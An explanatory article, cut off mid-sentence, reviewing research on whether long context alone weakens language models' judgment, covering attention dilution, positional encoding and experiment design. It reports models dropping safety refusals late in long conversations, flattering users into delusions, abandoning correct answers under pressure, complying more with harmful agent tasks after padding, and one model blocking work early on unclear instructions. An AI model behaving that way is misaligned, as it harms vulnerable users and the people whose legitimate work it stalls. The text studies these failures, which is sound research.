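# Does context length alone weaken a language model's independence of judgment?

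## What would it mean for length alone to weaken a model's judgment?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. A token can be a single character or a whole word such as "cat", and a long word takes several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words.

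A model's context is the input it uses to produce the next token, including the developer's instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic also counts the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. An ordinary conversation changes the context but not the numbers inside the model, which are set by training. So if a chatbot behaves differently at the three-hundredth message than at the third, and neither chance nor the surrounding software explains it, something about the context does. The amount of text is one possible cause among several.

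The context window is the largest context a model accepts. At the end of 2026, the leading models take about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for all four current Claude models, from the fast Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, takes 1,050,000 tokens, including at most 922,000 of input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, and AI Toolbox (2026) estimates that a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or a 1,500-page book. A year earlier, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.2, had a window of 400,000 tokens, as Harvey (2025) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Models anyone can download and run tend to have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, lists up to 256,000 tokens.

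Most real conversations are far shorter than that. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American college students each used one continuous chat for two weeks. The chats averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens, and the longest reached 116,129 tokens. The average chat would fill about 3 percent of a million-token window, but it would slightly exceed the 32,000 tokens that the Gemini app allows people without a paid plan, according to AI Toolbox. When a conversation outgrows its window, software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a shorter summary, a step developers call compaction. If the model then fails to follow an early instruction, it may no longer have that instruction, which is a different failure from disregarding one it still has.

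After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave in particular ways. This gives the model trained dispositions, which are tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or correcting a user's mistake. Since early 2023, for example, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, to answer in supportive language, and to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help (in the United States, the 988 hotline). The model generates each refusal token by token, like any other reply, with the whole context as input, so it is at least possible for the context to weaken the disposition to refuse.

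### Reports from long conversations

On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

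This is good evidence that the failure occurs, because the developer is admitting a fault in its own product, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI gave no failure rates and described no experiment. It said that "the back-and-forth" grows, a phrase that covers the number of messages and what they say as well as the amount of text. A person who returns to the subject of suicide over hundreds of messages may also plead, rephrase the request, or present it as fiction.

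The company later reported progress, with an updated GPT-5 over 95 percent reliable even in what The Decoder, a technology news site, called "longer, more challenging conversations". Because these conversations were both longer and harder, isolating the effect of length would require the score on equally difficult short conversations.

Other reports concern agreement more than safety rules. Jain and colleagues describe a ChatGPT user who, over a 300-hour conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Here too, much more than length changed, since the man's own messages presumably filled up with the theory the chatbot was helping him build.

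Developers also report the opposite, that their models stay focused during long tasks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-6*, says GPT-6 Astra is generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks. The same guide warns that the model can be more sensitive to information in its context, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file of stored instructions may cause it to pause and block work early. So a model can get better at handling length while responding more strongly to content. Staying on task is also only part of good judgment, because a model could stay focused on a task it should have refused.

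### Five kinds of behaviour to measure

"Judgment" is a loose word when applied to a language model. Here, independence of judgment means giving the answer that the reasons support, and keeping to trained dispositions, when nothing relevant in the context has changed. Nobody can read a model's convictions directly, so researchers put the same question or request to it with and without a long context and compare the results. They can measure independence through five kinds of behaviour.

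Refusal of harmful requests is the easiest part of a model's judgment to measure. A researcher sends the model a set of such requests and records the share it refuses, called the refusal rate. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Independent judgment also includes keeping a correct answer under pressure. In a common test, researchers ask a model a factual question and follow its reply with "Are you sure?" In earlier work that Jain and colleagues review, models often abandoned correct answers. A related tendency is agreement sycophancy, which means affirming or flattering users when an impartial answer would not. Jain and colleagues measured it with requests for personal advice, using another model to judge whether the reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user.

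Researchers can check at any point in a conversation whether a model is still following a standing instruction. If the opening message tells the model to answer only in French, they can check whether the fifth and fiftieth replies are in French. A decline in compliance is called instruction drift. Persona drift is a movement away from the assistant persona, the character and manner that training gave the model. It is harder to score because many different replies could fit the persona.

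The last is giving stable opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, provide a notation for this. Let *x* be a question, *y* the model's answer and *c* the accumulated text. A shift is the change from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), the probability of each answer with no prior context, to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), its probability with that context. Probabilities matter because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries even when nothing has changed.

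In one version the model picks one of two opposing statements. In another it rates its agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and the researchers count movement against the starting position as positive:

*d* = *s* · (*y*<sub>after</sub> − *y*<sub>before</sub>), where *s* = +1 if the model started below 50 and −1 if it started above.

A model that moves from 30 to 55 scores +25, one that moves from 80 to 60 scores +20, and one that hardens from 30 to 10 scores −20. Geng and colleagues also tested whether models' behaviour matched their stated positions, by giving them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a stance. The two did not always change together. After debates with another model, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.0 percent. Judgment may therefore weaken in one respect but not another, so a result on one of the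 five measures is a poor guide to the others.

### Erosion and warranted change

All of these measures detect change, which can be good. In the debates that Geng and colleagues staged, GPT-5 shifted its stated beliefs in 54.7 percent of cases after ten rounds. This is not necessarily alarming, because a model from a different developer was arguing for the opposite side. Half of the questions were moral dilemmas, on which thoughtful people disagree and sometimes change their minds. The other half were safety queries that one of the two models had accepted and the other had refused, so a shift could be toward caution or away from it.

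A model can revise its view in response to a good argument without losing its independence, and refusing ever to revise would just be stubborn. If a user points out that the model has misread a date, for example, the model should correct itself. The term "erosion" is best kept for changes that no relevant reason in the context explains. By that standard, it is unclear how much of the 54.7 percent is erosion. Some of it may reflect GPT-5 responding to sound arguments, and some may reflect GPT-5 giving in to an opponent who kept arguing.

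Changes in safety behaviour also need careful interpretation, because what the user has said may justify them. Suppose someone asks which doses of a common painkiller are dangerous. A model should answer plainly if this is the opening question, but very differently if it follows forty messages about wanting to die. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT meant to catch risk that emerges over the course of a conversation. A refusal rate that rises late in a conversation may therefore be warranted. A falling rate may also be warranted if the user has since shown that she is a nurse with a professional reason to ask, though a model has little means of checking this.

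OpenAI's hotline example is clearly erosion, because a suicidal person does not need help any less just because many messages have passed. But a change can be unwarranted even if length did not produce it. If a user asks "Are you sure?" ten times in a row and the model abandons a correct answer, the change is unwarranted, because the user has given almost no reason to doubt the answer. It is still a content effect, which is a change in behaviour that comes from what the text says or demonstrates, however long the text is. A length effect is a change that comes from the amount of text, regardless of what it says.

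If length alone changed a model's answers, it would nearly always be weakening the model's judgment, because a conversation reaching 200,000 tokens is hardly ever a reason to answer differently. The clearest evidence of this effect would be a model that changes a correct answer, or drops a refusal, after irrelevant text. If the added text is relevant, someone has to decide how good the reasons in it were, and people can dispute that decision on moral and political questions.

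### What else grows in a long context

In everyday use, text rarely accumulates by itself. At least six things tend to increase together:

1. The number of tokens. This alone is sheer length.
2. The number of turns, meaning exchanges between user and model. Each one is another opportunity for the user to push and for the model to slip.
3. The distance from the first instruction, which sits further and further back as messages pile up behind it.
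4. The share of irrelevant text. Old topics remain in the context after the user has moved on, so the passage that matters now makes up less of the whole. This is dilution, and whether it does harm depends on how a model distributes its attention.
5. Demonstrations of behaviour. The model's earlier replies stay in front of it, and twenty small concessions to a user are also twenty examples of conceding.
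6. Knowledge of the user, including opinions, hopes and the kind of answer that pleases.

A conversation with more turns is more likely to contain a bad reply even if the model's judgment never weakens. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being bad, independent of what came before, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 3 percent in a conversation of three turns and 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent, in one of a hundred. Users would rightly report that long conversations go wrong more often, although the model is as reliable at the end as at the start. A report that a chatbot "eventually" broke a rule is therefore equally consistent with a constant failure rate and with weakening judgment. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations.

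The six can also vary separately, so the question can be answered. A user who pastes in a long report adds 200,000 tokens in a single turn, with no concessions and little personal information. The students' chats added turns and personal detail quickly but grew slowly in length, because each query and its reply came to roughly 380 tokens. A developer can repeat the opening instruction at the end of a long context, which removes the distance without reducing the length.

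A model can learn about a user from very little text. Many chatbots condense past conversations into a short memory profile, and Jain and colleagues compared the effect of these profiles with that of the conversations themselves. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, agreement sycophancy rose more with the profile (45 percent for Gemini) than with the conversations. Length alone cannot explain this difference, since the profile is the shorter text. But knowledge of the user cannot be the whole explanation either, because Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable after synthetic conversations that came from none of the participants.

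## How could more text, whatever it says, change what a model does?

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses an operation called attention. When the model produces a token, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes. If the amount of text alone can change a model's behaviour, attention is a likely mechanism, because added text enters the same calculation as the relevant text.

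### Scores, softmax and weights

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads, small units that work side by side. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out what a head does. From each token's vector it computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the newest token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of every token in the context, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives each token a score, and a higher score means a better match. A function named softmax then turns the scores *s* into weights *w*:

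*w*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>s<sub>N</sub></sup>)

Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

The weights always sum to one. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding a fourth token with a score of 0 lowers the first token's weight to 61 percent, even though that token matches the query as well as before. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every new token lowers the weights of the others.

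### Dilution

The same arithmetic works for a whole instruction. Let the instruction have *m* tokens, each scoring *a* points above the *n* other tokens in the context, which all score *s*. Softmax gives the instruction a share of

*m*·*e*<sup>s+a</sup> / (*m*·*e*<sup>s+a</sup> + *n*·*e*<sup>s</sup>) = *m*·*e*<sup>a</sup> / (*m*·*e*<sup>a</sup> + *n*)

For an instruction of 50 tokens with a lead of 3 points, the top of the fraction is about 50 × 20, or 1,000, since *e*<sup>3</sup> is about 20. With 1,000 other tokens, the instruction gets about 50 percent of the attention. With 10,000 it gets 9 percent, and with 100,000 it gets 1 percent. If the other text grew a hundredfold, the share would stay at 50 percent only if *e*<sup>a</sup> also grew a hundredfold, so *a* would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, to 7.6.

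Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. In the worst case, a token keeps a fixed share of attention only if its lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of the context's length. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), one token needs a lead of about ln *N* to hold half the attention among *N* tokens, which is 11.5 for 100,000 tokens.

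Only some real heads can produce such leads. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's small Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so a lead of 3 is ordinary, but a lead of 7.6 exceeds the average gap. They also proved that if scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens, *n*, grows. With a gap of 5.8 and 100,000 tokens, no single token could get more than about 0.3 percent of the attention. But the widest gap in the larger model was 32.7, and with that gap the proof sets no useful limit at any context length in use today.

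Dilution also depends on what the added text is, because *a* measures how much better the instruction matches than its competitors do. If the new text matches so poorly that the lead is 6 points instead of 3, the same dilution takes twenty times as many tokens. Bansal and colleagues planted a bug in a code repository, or an error in a log of bank transactions, and added more and more surrounding lines. The accuracy of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models fell sharply, although the planted text stayed the same. The added lines were more code or transactions, which closely resemble the planted text, so random words might have lowered accuracy much less.

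The formula applies most directly to things written in the context, such as instructions and facts. A disposition to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the model's parameters, where added text cannot dilute it. But the model still has to detect that a request is dangerous, and the words that reveal the danger are in the context. Dilution could weaken a refusal by reducing the weight of those words.

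### What the formula leaves out

A real model has many attention heads in many layers, and they specialise. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that about 5 percent of heads do most of the finding and copying of earlier text, and that largely the same heads do this after chat training. Attention averaged over all heads can therefore look badly diluted while these few heads still find the right passage.

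*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this dilution of attention in Qwen3-8B. The model had to follow a path through a list of connections, and its accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90 percent to about 20 percent as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5 percent, but the absolute amount of attention it received fell along with accuracy. When the researchers used these heads to pick out relevant tokens and boosted those tokens in every head, scores on two harder tests rose by up to 25 percent relative to a standard extension method. This intervention is stronger evidence for dilution than the correlation is, at least when the task is to find something among many similar items.

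However, low attention need not mean low influence. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the value step can cancel out irrelevant tokens, so that they receive attention weight but contribute nothing. A later rescaling step can then restore the weak remaining signal to full strength. The formula also assumes that attention spreads evenly over the other tokens, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that attention to an opening instruction stayed nearly constant within a reply and dropped between turns.

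Models can also learn to focus their attention better. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that, on one 4,096-token example, only 13.5 percent of attention went to the content of the context after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the rest went to the opening tokens, which acted as a "sink" for attention that had no better target. With a training method designed to counter dilution, the content received 41.4 percent of attention at the same context length.

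Another remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the context. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that, for a simplified transformer, the right factor grows as the logarithm of the context length. Some Qwen models already scale their scores this way. The dilution formula shows why this helps. If *a* equals ln *n*, then *e*<sup>a</sup> equals *n*, and the share becomes *m*·*n* / (*m*·*n* + *n*) = *m* / (*m* + 1), which no longer depends on *n*. Too large a factor is also harmful, because each token then attends only to itself. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), no single factor suits every head.

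Some newer designs avoid softmax over the whole context. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a replacement that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The Korean model Solar Open 2 reaches a million tokens by mixing in linear attention, which needs less computation, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that only 24 of 93 layers use full attention in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which also takes a million tokens.

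A model can miss the right text even when its attention is not diluted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and compared two designs, HiLS and NSA, that attend only to selected blocks of the context. In both, the concentration of attention stayed about the same as the text grew. HiLS still found a planted fact 99 percent of the time at 512,000 tokens, but NSA's success rate fell from 89 percent at 8,000 tokens to 25 percent at 32,000 because it increasingly ranked the wrong blocks first.

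### Distances that training rarely covered

Longer text also puts some tokens farther apart. Models represent word order with a position encoding, and most current models use rotary encodings. These rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the score only through the difference in angle, which depends on the distance between the two tokens.

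Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, in a typical model with a window of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns across the window and the slowest about a hundredth of one turn. In a longer text the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

The failure can be abrupt. Hu and colleagues trained a small model with rotary encodings on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The model found a planted fact every time at that length and never at 16,000. They then applied YaRN, a method that slows the rotations to keep the angles within the range seen in training and also sharpens attention. Without retraining, the model found the fact 99 percent of the time at 16,000 tokens and 44 percent of the time at 128,000. The planted facts were of the same kind throughout, so this failure comes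 from length.

Users of commercial chatbots should rarely meet such a sudden drop in performance, since developers normally train a model on longer texts before they offer a longer window. A milder problem can remain inside the window, because long distances between tokens are rare even in long texts. A text of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs that are *i* tokens apart, so the greatest distance occurs only once. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted distances in a widely used training collection, cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 5 percent of the pairs were 1,536 or more tokens apart. The researchers then made seven open models reuse common distances in place of rare ones, while leaving distances between nearby tokens unchanged. Scores on a test with four planted facts rose by 18 points on average. Because the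 models' parameters had not changed, this is good evidence that unfamiliar distances were part of the problem in models of that period.

Developers still do most training on short texts. The first training stage for the language model A.X K1 used 7 trillion tokens in pieces of 4,096, and the stage that extended its context to 32,000 tokens used 600 billion (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). The stages that extended the context of its successor, A.X K2, to 128,000 tokens used about 360 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

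Wu and colleagues show that distance can also reverse which of two tokens a head weights more heavily. In their illustration, a query for "country" gives more weight to the key "France" than to "chair" when both are near, but more to "chair" at some greater distance. They adjusted the fast-rotating components without retraining and improved scores by up to 20 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 25 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Those were the largest gains across many tasks, which tested retrieval and reasoning. Such a reversal could in principle make a head give too little weight to the sign of danger in a request, but these results do not show that this happens.

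### Safety training on short texts

A model might handle long texts well and still be less safe in them. Developers extend a model's context window by training it on long material chosen for its usefulness, which for both A.X models included code repositories and long chains of reasoning. If most training examples of refusing a dangerous request are a few sentences long, the model has been trained to work at 100,000 tokens but hardly ever to refuse at that length. Its refusals may therefore carry over to longer texts less well than its skills do.

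Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *LongSafety* by training models on safe answers to risky questions, with inputs averaging about 41,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions and answers with the long context removed. Both versions also included general long-text training. On a multiple-choice safety test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the safe response 43.2 percent of the time before training, 50.4 percent after the short version and 54.5 percent after the long one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 51.4, 59.1 and 63.7 percent.

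The long version worked better, but the short version alone gave over 60 percent of the gain. The remaining advantage may also have little to do with matching lengths. On a test made of short adversarial prompts, the Llama model scored 33.7 percent after the long version and 13.8 percent after the short one, so training with long contexts may simply be better safety training. The short-text explanation is plausible, but its support is modest and comes from small models that are now two years old.

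### The rival account: inference from context

All these routes make length itself a cause. Another explanation is that a long conversation changes a model only because it contains more evidence about what kind of text this is and how its characters behave. A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, and to continue a page well, it has to recognize whether the page is a court transcript, a comic story or a quarrel on a forum. Later training makes a careful assistant the default character, but the model still uses the conversation so far as evidence.

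Concessions that build up over a long conversation could look like an effect of length. Suppose the model's predictions start with odds of 1,000 to 1 that this is a text in which the assistant keeps to its principles rather than one in which it gives way. Suppose also that each concession to the user is twice as likely in the second kind of text. Each concession then halves the odds. After ten concessions they are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 the other way. Filler that is equally likely in both kinds of text would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1, even if it ran to a million tokens.

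The numbers are invented, and a model need not combine evidence so neatly. But the example shows how behaviour could change steadily over a conversation without any loss of attention. It also fits an odd result from Li and colleagues, who found that in dialogues between two chatbots, a model gradually began following its partner's instruction as it stopped following its own. Weaker attention to its own instruction could explain why it stopped following it, but the new behaviour must have come from what the partner wrote.

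### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results when researchers change a context in controlled ways. In the table, "relevant text" means the instruction, request or evidence on which the right answer depends. The first row compares a long context with a short one. The second and third rows start with a long context that has the relevant text at the beginning, and the changes keep the context's length the same. In the last row, a summary replaces a long conversation in which the model's behaviour has already shifted.

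| Change | Dilution | Unfamiliar distances | Short-text safety training | Inference from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add contentless filler | Judgment weakens steadily | Judgment weakens once distances become rare | Judgment weakens beyond the lengths used in safety training | Little or no change |
| Move relevant text to the end | Little recovery | Recovery | Little recovery | Little change, as the evidence is the same |
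| Repeat relevant text throughout | Recovery | Recovery | Little recovery | Same or firmer, as each copy adds evidence |
| Replace a long conversation with a short summary | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | The shift persists if the summary keeps the evidence |

Repeating an instruction restores its share in the dilution formula. If the 50-token instruction from the earlier example appears a hundred times among 100,000 other tokens, *m* becomes 5,000 and the share returns to 50 percent. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) made this comparison with safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful text. Repetition prevented most but not all of the loss.

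Moving the relevant text is a less decisive test than the table suggests. Dilution alone predicts no benefit from the move, because the formula ignores order. But real models tend to give extra attention to the beginning and end of a context, as *FocuSFT* notes. Either unfamiliar distances or dilution combined with this tendency could therefore explain a recovery after the move.

Results from filler text can also be hard to interpret. A model might treat ten thousand random words as evidence of a corrupted file or a test, and change its behavior for that reason. On the inference account, this change should come early and then level off, whereas dilution should continue as the filler grows. Even if filler has no effect, dilution may still occur in other contexts, since random words may get attention scores too low to draw weight away from other text.

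The summary is the most informative case for conversations because it removes the length but keeps much of the content. Short memory profiles made several chatbots more agreeable than full conversations did, which fits the inference explanation, although a profile also concentrates facts about the user.

The answer may differ between models. In *LongSafety* (a separate project from Huang's of the same name), Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired risky instructions with documents of increasing length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. Two versions of GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, which would be expected if those words supplied most of the evidence. Two Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Dilution or distance could explain that decline, but the later paragraphs were still about the risky subject, so they may also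 have kept adding evidence.

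## How can an experiment separate length from content?

The most obvious test, asking a model the same question at turn 1 and turn 50 and comparing the answers, doesn't separate length from content because both change between the two turns. Unless the experiment is designed to prevent it, the context at turn 50 also includes the model's earlier answer to the question. The added length, the new content, or the earlier answer could each explain a different answer.

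Using real conversations does not by itself separate length from content. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots, and had newer models write replies at selected points. When the researchers supplied another 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. But those messages came from the same conversations, so they added more of the troubled exchange as well as more text.

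The researchers then tried to separate length from content with a regression, which estimated the effect of extra messages while accounting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusion-related behaviour. This suggests that length itself matters, but the regression did not account for what the users had written. Statistical adjustment can only account for content that researchers have measured, whereas an experiment can replace all of the content and keep the length the same.

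### Two contrasts

Such an experiment needs at least three conditions: no added text, filler, and real text of the same length as the filler. Let *r* be the share of trials in which the model behaves as it should. Then:

length effect = *r*(no added text) − *r*(filler)

content effect = *r*(filler) − *r*(real text)

A positive number is a fall in good behaviour, and the two add up to the total fall.

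*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) used these contrasts in a simple retrieval task. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code at the end. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 percent of the time, so length alone had almost no effect. When similar sentences giving codes for various nouns filled the same positions, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

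A content effect is not necessarily an error, though. Many of the added sentences gave a different code for the river, and nothing in the context marked 4821 as the right one, so even a careful human reader would have had to guess.

Length may also matter more with some kinds of content than with others. Dilution depends on what the added text is, so finding no length effect with filler doesn't prove that a long real conversation is as safe as a short one. Comparing real conversations of different lengths brings back the original problem, because the longer ones also have more in them. In Liu's contexts, the average number of rival codes for the river rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768 tokens.

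An experiment can hold length fixed and compare contexts with different numbers of rivals to the right code. At 2,048 tokens with no rivals, the typical probability of the right code was about 3 percent lower than in a short context. It was 75 percent lower with one rival and 97 percent lower with six or more. An experiment can also test short and long contexts, each with and without the content of interest. The interaction between length and content is the length effect with the content minus the length effect without it.

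### What to use as filler

No filler is free of content. Each of the usual comparison texts removes some differences and leaves others.

| Comparison text | What it is for | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Length without words | Long runs of blanks are unusual and may do harm themselves |
| Random tokens | Length without meaning | The text is strange, and a model may take it for a damaged file or a test |
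| Unrelated prose | Length in normal language | Subject, tone and genre, and the lack of turns between user and assistant |
| Unrelated real conversations | Length and turn-taking | They demonstrate how an assistant behaves, including that it answers |
| Shuffled real text | The same words without the thread of the conversation | Topic, tone and many of the user's opinions survive, and the order is odd |
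| Repeated relevant text | Length without dilution | Repetition adds emphasis and is itself unusual |
| Short summary of the real text | Content without length | It drops details and concentrates the rest |

The choice of filler can greatly change the measured effect of length. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice exam questions with and without 4,096 tokens of padding. The model scored 59.1 percent without padding. Neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points, to 57.5 percent, and whitespace lowered it by 23.1 points, to 36.0 percent.

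Some researchers hide the filler from the model's attention so that it cannot distract, but still count its positions. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Hiding the text leaves a long gap in the positions that does not occur in training, so the method tests the effect of unfamiliar distances more than the effect of length as users experience it.

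In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of padding in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles related to the task, random tokens, and a list of other tasks. The paddings were meant to be equally long, so the differences came from their content, even though all four might have passed for filler. The list also came with an instruction to ignore it, which gave the model another instruction to follow. The researchers also worried that related articles on a subject such as disinformation might prompt refusals.

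Padding from the same source as the test material is another weak control. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes a design meant to isolate length by placing passages from other questions in the same dataset before the passage with the answer. These passages are irrelevant to the question but resemble the evidence, and Liu's results suggest that this resemblance can cause most of the drop in performance.

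Filler for a conversation should also have turns, but those turns give the model examples of how an assistant behaves. Jain and colleagues used length-matched synthetic chats that ChatGPT wrote about facts and writing tasks, so each chat shows an assistant readily doing what the user asks. These examples matter in a test of refusals, though they may be harmless in a test of arithmetic.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, kept the turns of a conversation but removed most of the content. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a second version, they repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's final answers improved by 0.069 with the short version and by 0.068 with the long one, so restoring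 the length removed almost none of the gain (the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.039 to 0.035). Replies were limited to 1,000 tokens, so this is evidence about fairly short contexts. The averages also combine opposite effects on different tasks. In a larger set of conversations, removing the earlier replies helped with choosing software functions but hurt with writing code, where the old replies presumably contained useful work.

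Repeating relevant text lengthens a context without lowering the share of it that is relevant, as Chen and colleagues did in *LongGuard*. A summary shortens the context, but it may come with extra instructions. For example, the memory profiles that Jain and colleagues tested came in a prompt with an instruction about personalization, which the researchers suggest may have raised agreement more than the facts about the user did.

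Since every filler text has some content, a good study uses several very different ones. If random words, fiction and old conversations all lower a score by the same amount, length is the likely cause. If only one lowers it, the cause is probably something about that text.

The lengths also have to match, which is easy to get wrong. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), the irrelevant text was at first only about a quarter as long as the legal passages, and the researchers had to rebuild it. Li and colleagues matched their replacements by word count, but the token counts still differed substantially. The gap between word and token counts can be large across languages. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives the example of Norwegian, which writes "information density" as one word, so a text can have fewer words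 than its English equivalent but more tokens. It is safest to match lengths in tokens, counted with the tested model's own tokenizer. Hadeliya and colleagues could not do this for every model, because some developers do not publish their tokenizers.

### Testing a copy of the conversation

Asking a test question changes the conversation. If a researcher asks a model for its view on a moral question at turn 10, the question and answer are still in the context at turn 20, and the model may repeat its answer just to stay consistent. The model may also infer from repeated questions that it is being tested.

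Forking lets a researcher test the model without disturbing the conversation. The researcher saves the conversation at a chosen point, asks the test question in a copy, records the answer and discards the copy. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method at 12 points in a long programming session, and also gave the model the same questions after filler of matching length. The filler is essential because forking alone doesn't separate length from content, which still grow together from one fork to the next.

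Researchers can also use a saved conversation to ask many questions at the same point, repeat each one, and test models that did not take part in the original. Moore and colleagues replayed transcripts this way. Each tested model answered a user's message, and the next test returned to the original transcript rather than continuing from the new answer.

Replaying recorded conversations makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. GPT-4o had written 89.5 percent of the chatbot's messages in the source collection, so a newer model had to continue from replies it might never have given. The users' later messages are also fixed, so a replay cannot show whether a real user who got a firmer answer would have calmed down, argued harder or left.

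### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher tests whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure. She writes a factual question and its correct answer into contexts of different lengths, has the user reply "Are you sure?", and records whether the model keeps the answer. Supplying the first answer gives every condition the same starting point. If she let the model answer freely and kept only the trials that began correctly, fewer hard questions might remain in the long-context trials, which would make the model look firmer than it is.

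She runs 200 trials in each of four conditions, or cells:

| Text added before the question | Correct answer kept |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50,000 tokens of filler | 84% |
| A real conversation of 50,000 tokens | 62% |
| A short summary of that conversation | 70% |

The length effect is 90 − 84 = 6 points, and the content effect is 84 − 62 = 22 points. Someone who compared only the first and third rows would see a fall of 28 points and might attribute all of it to length.

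Some of the difference could be chance. For two proportions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each from *n* independent trials, the 95 percent margin on their difference is approximately

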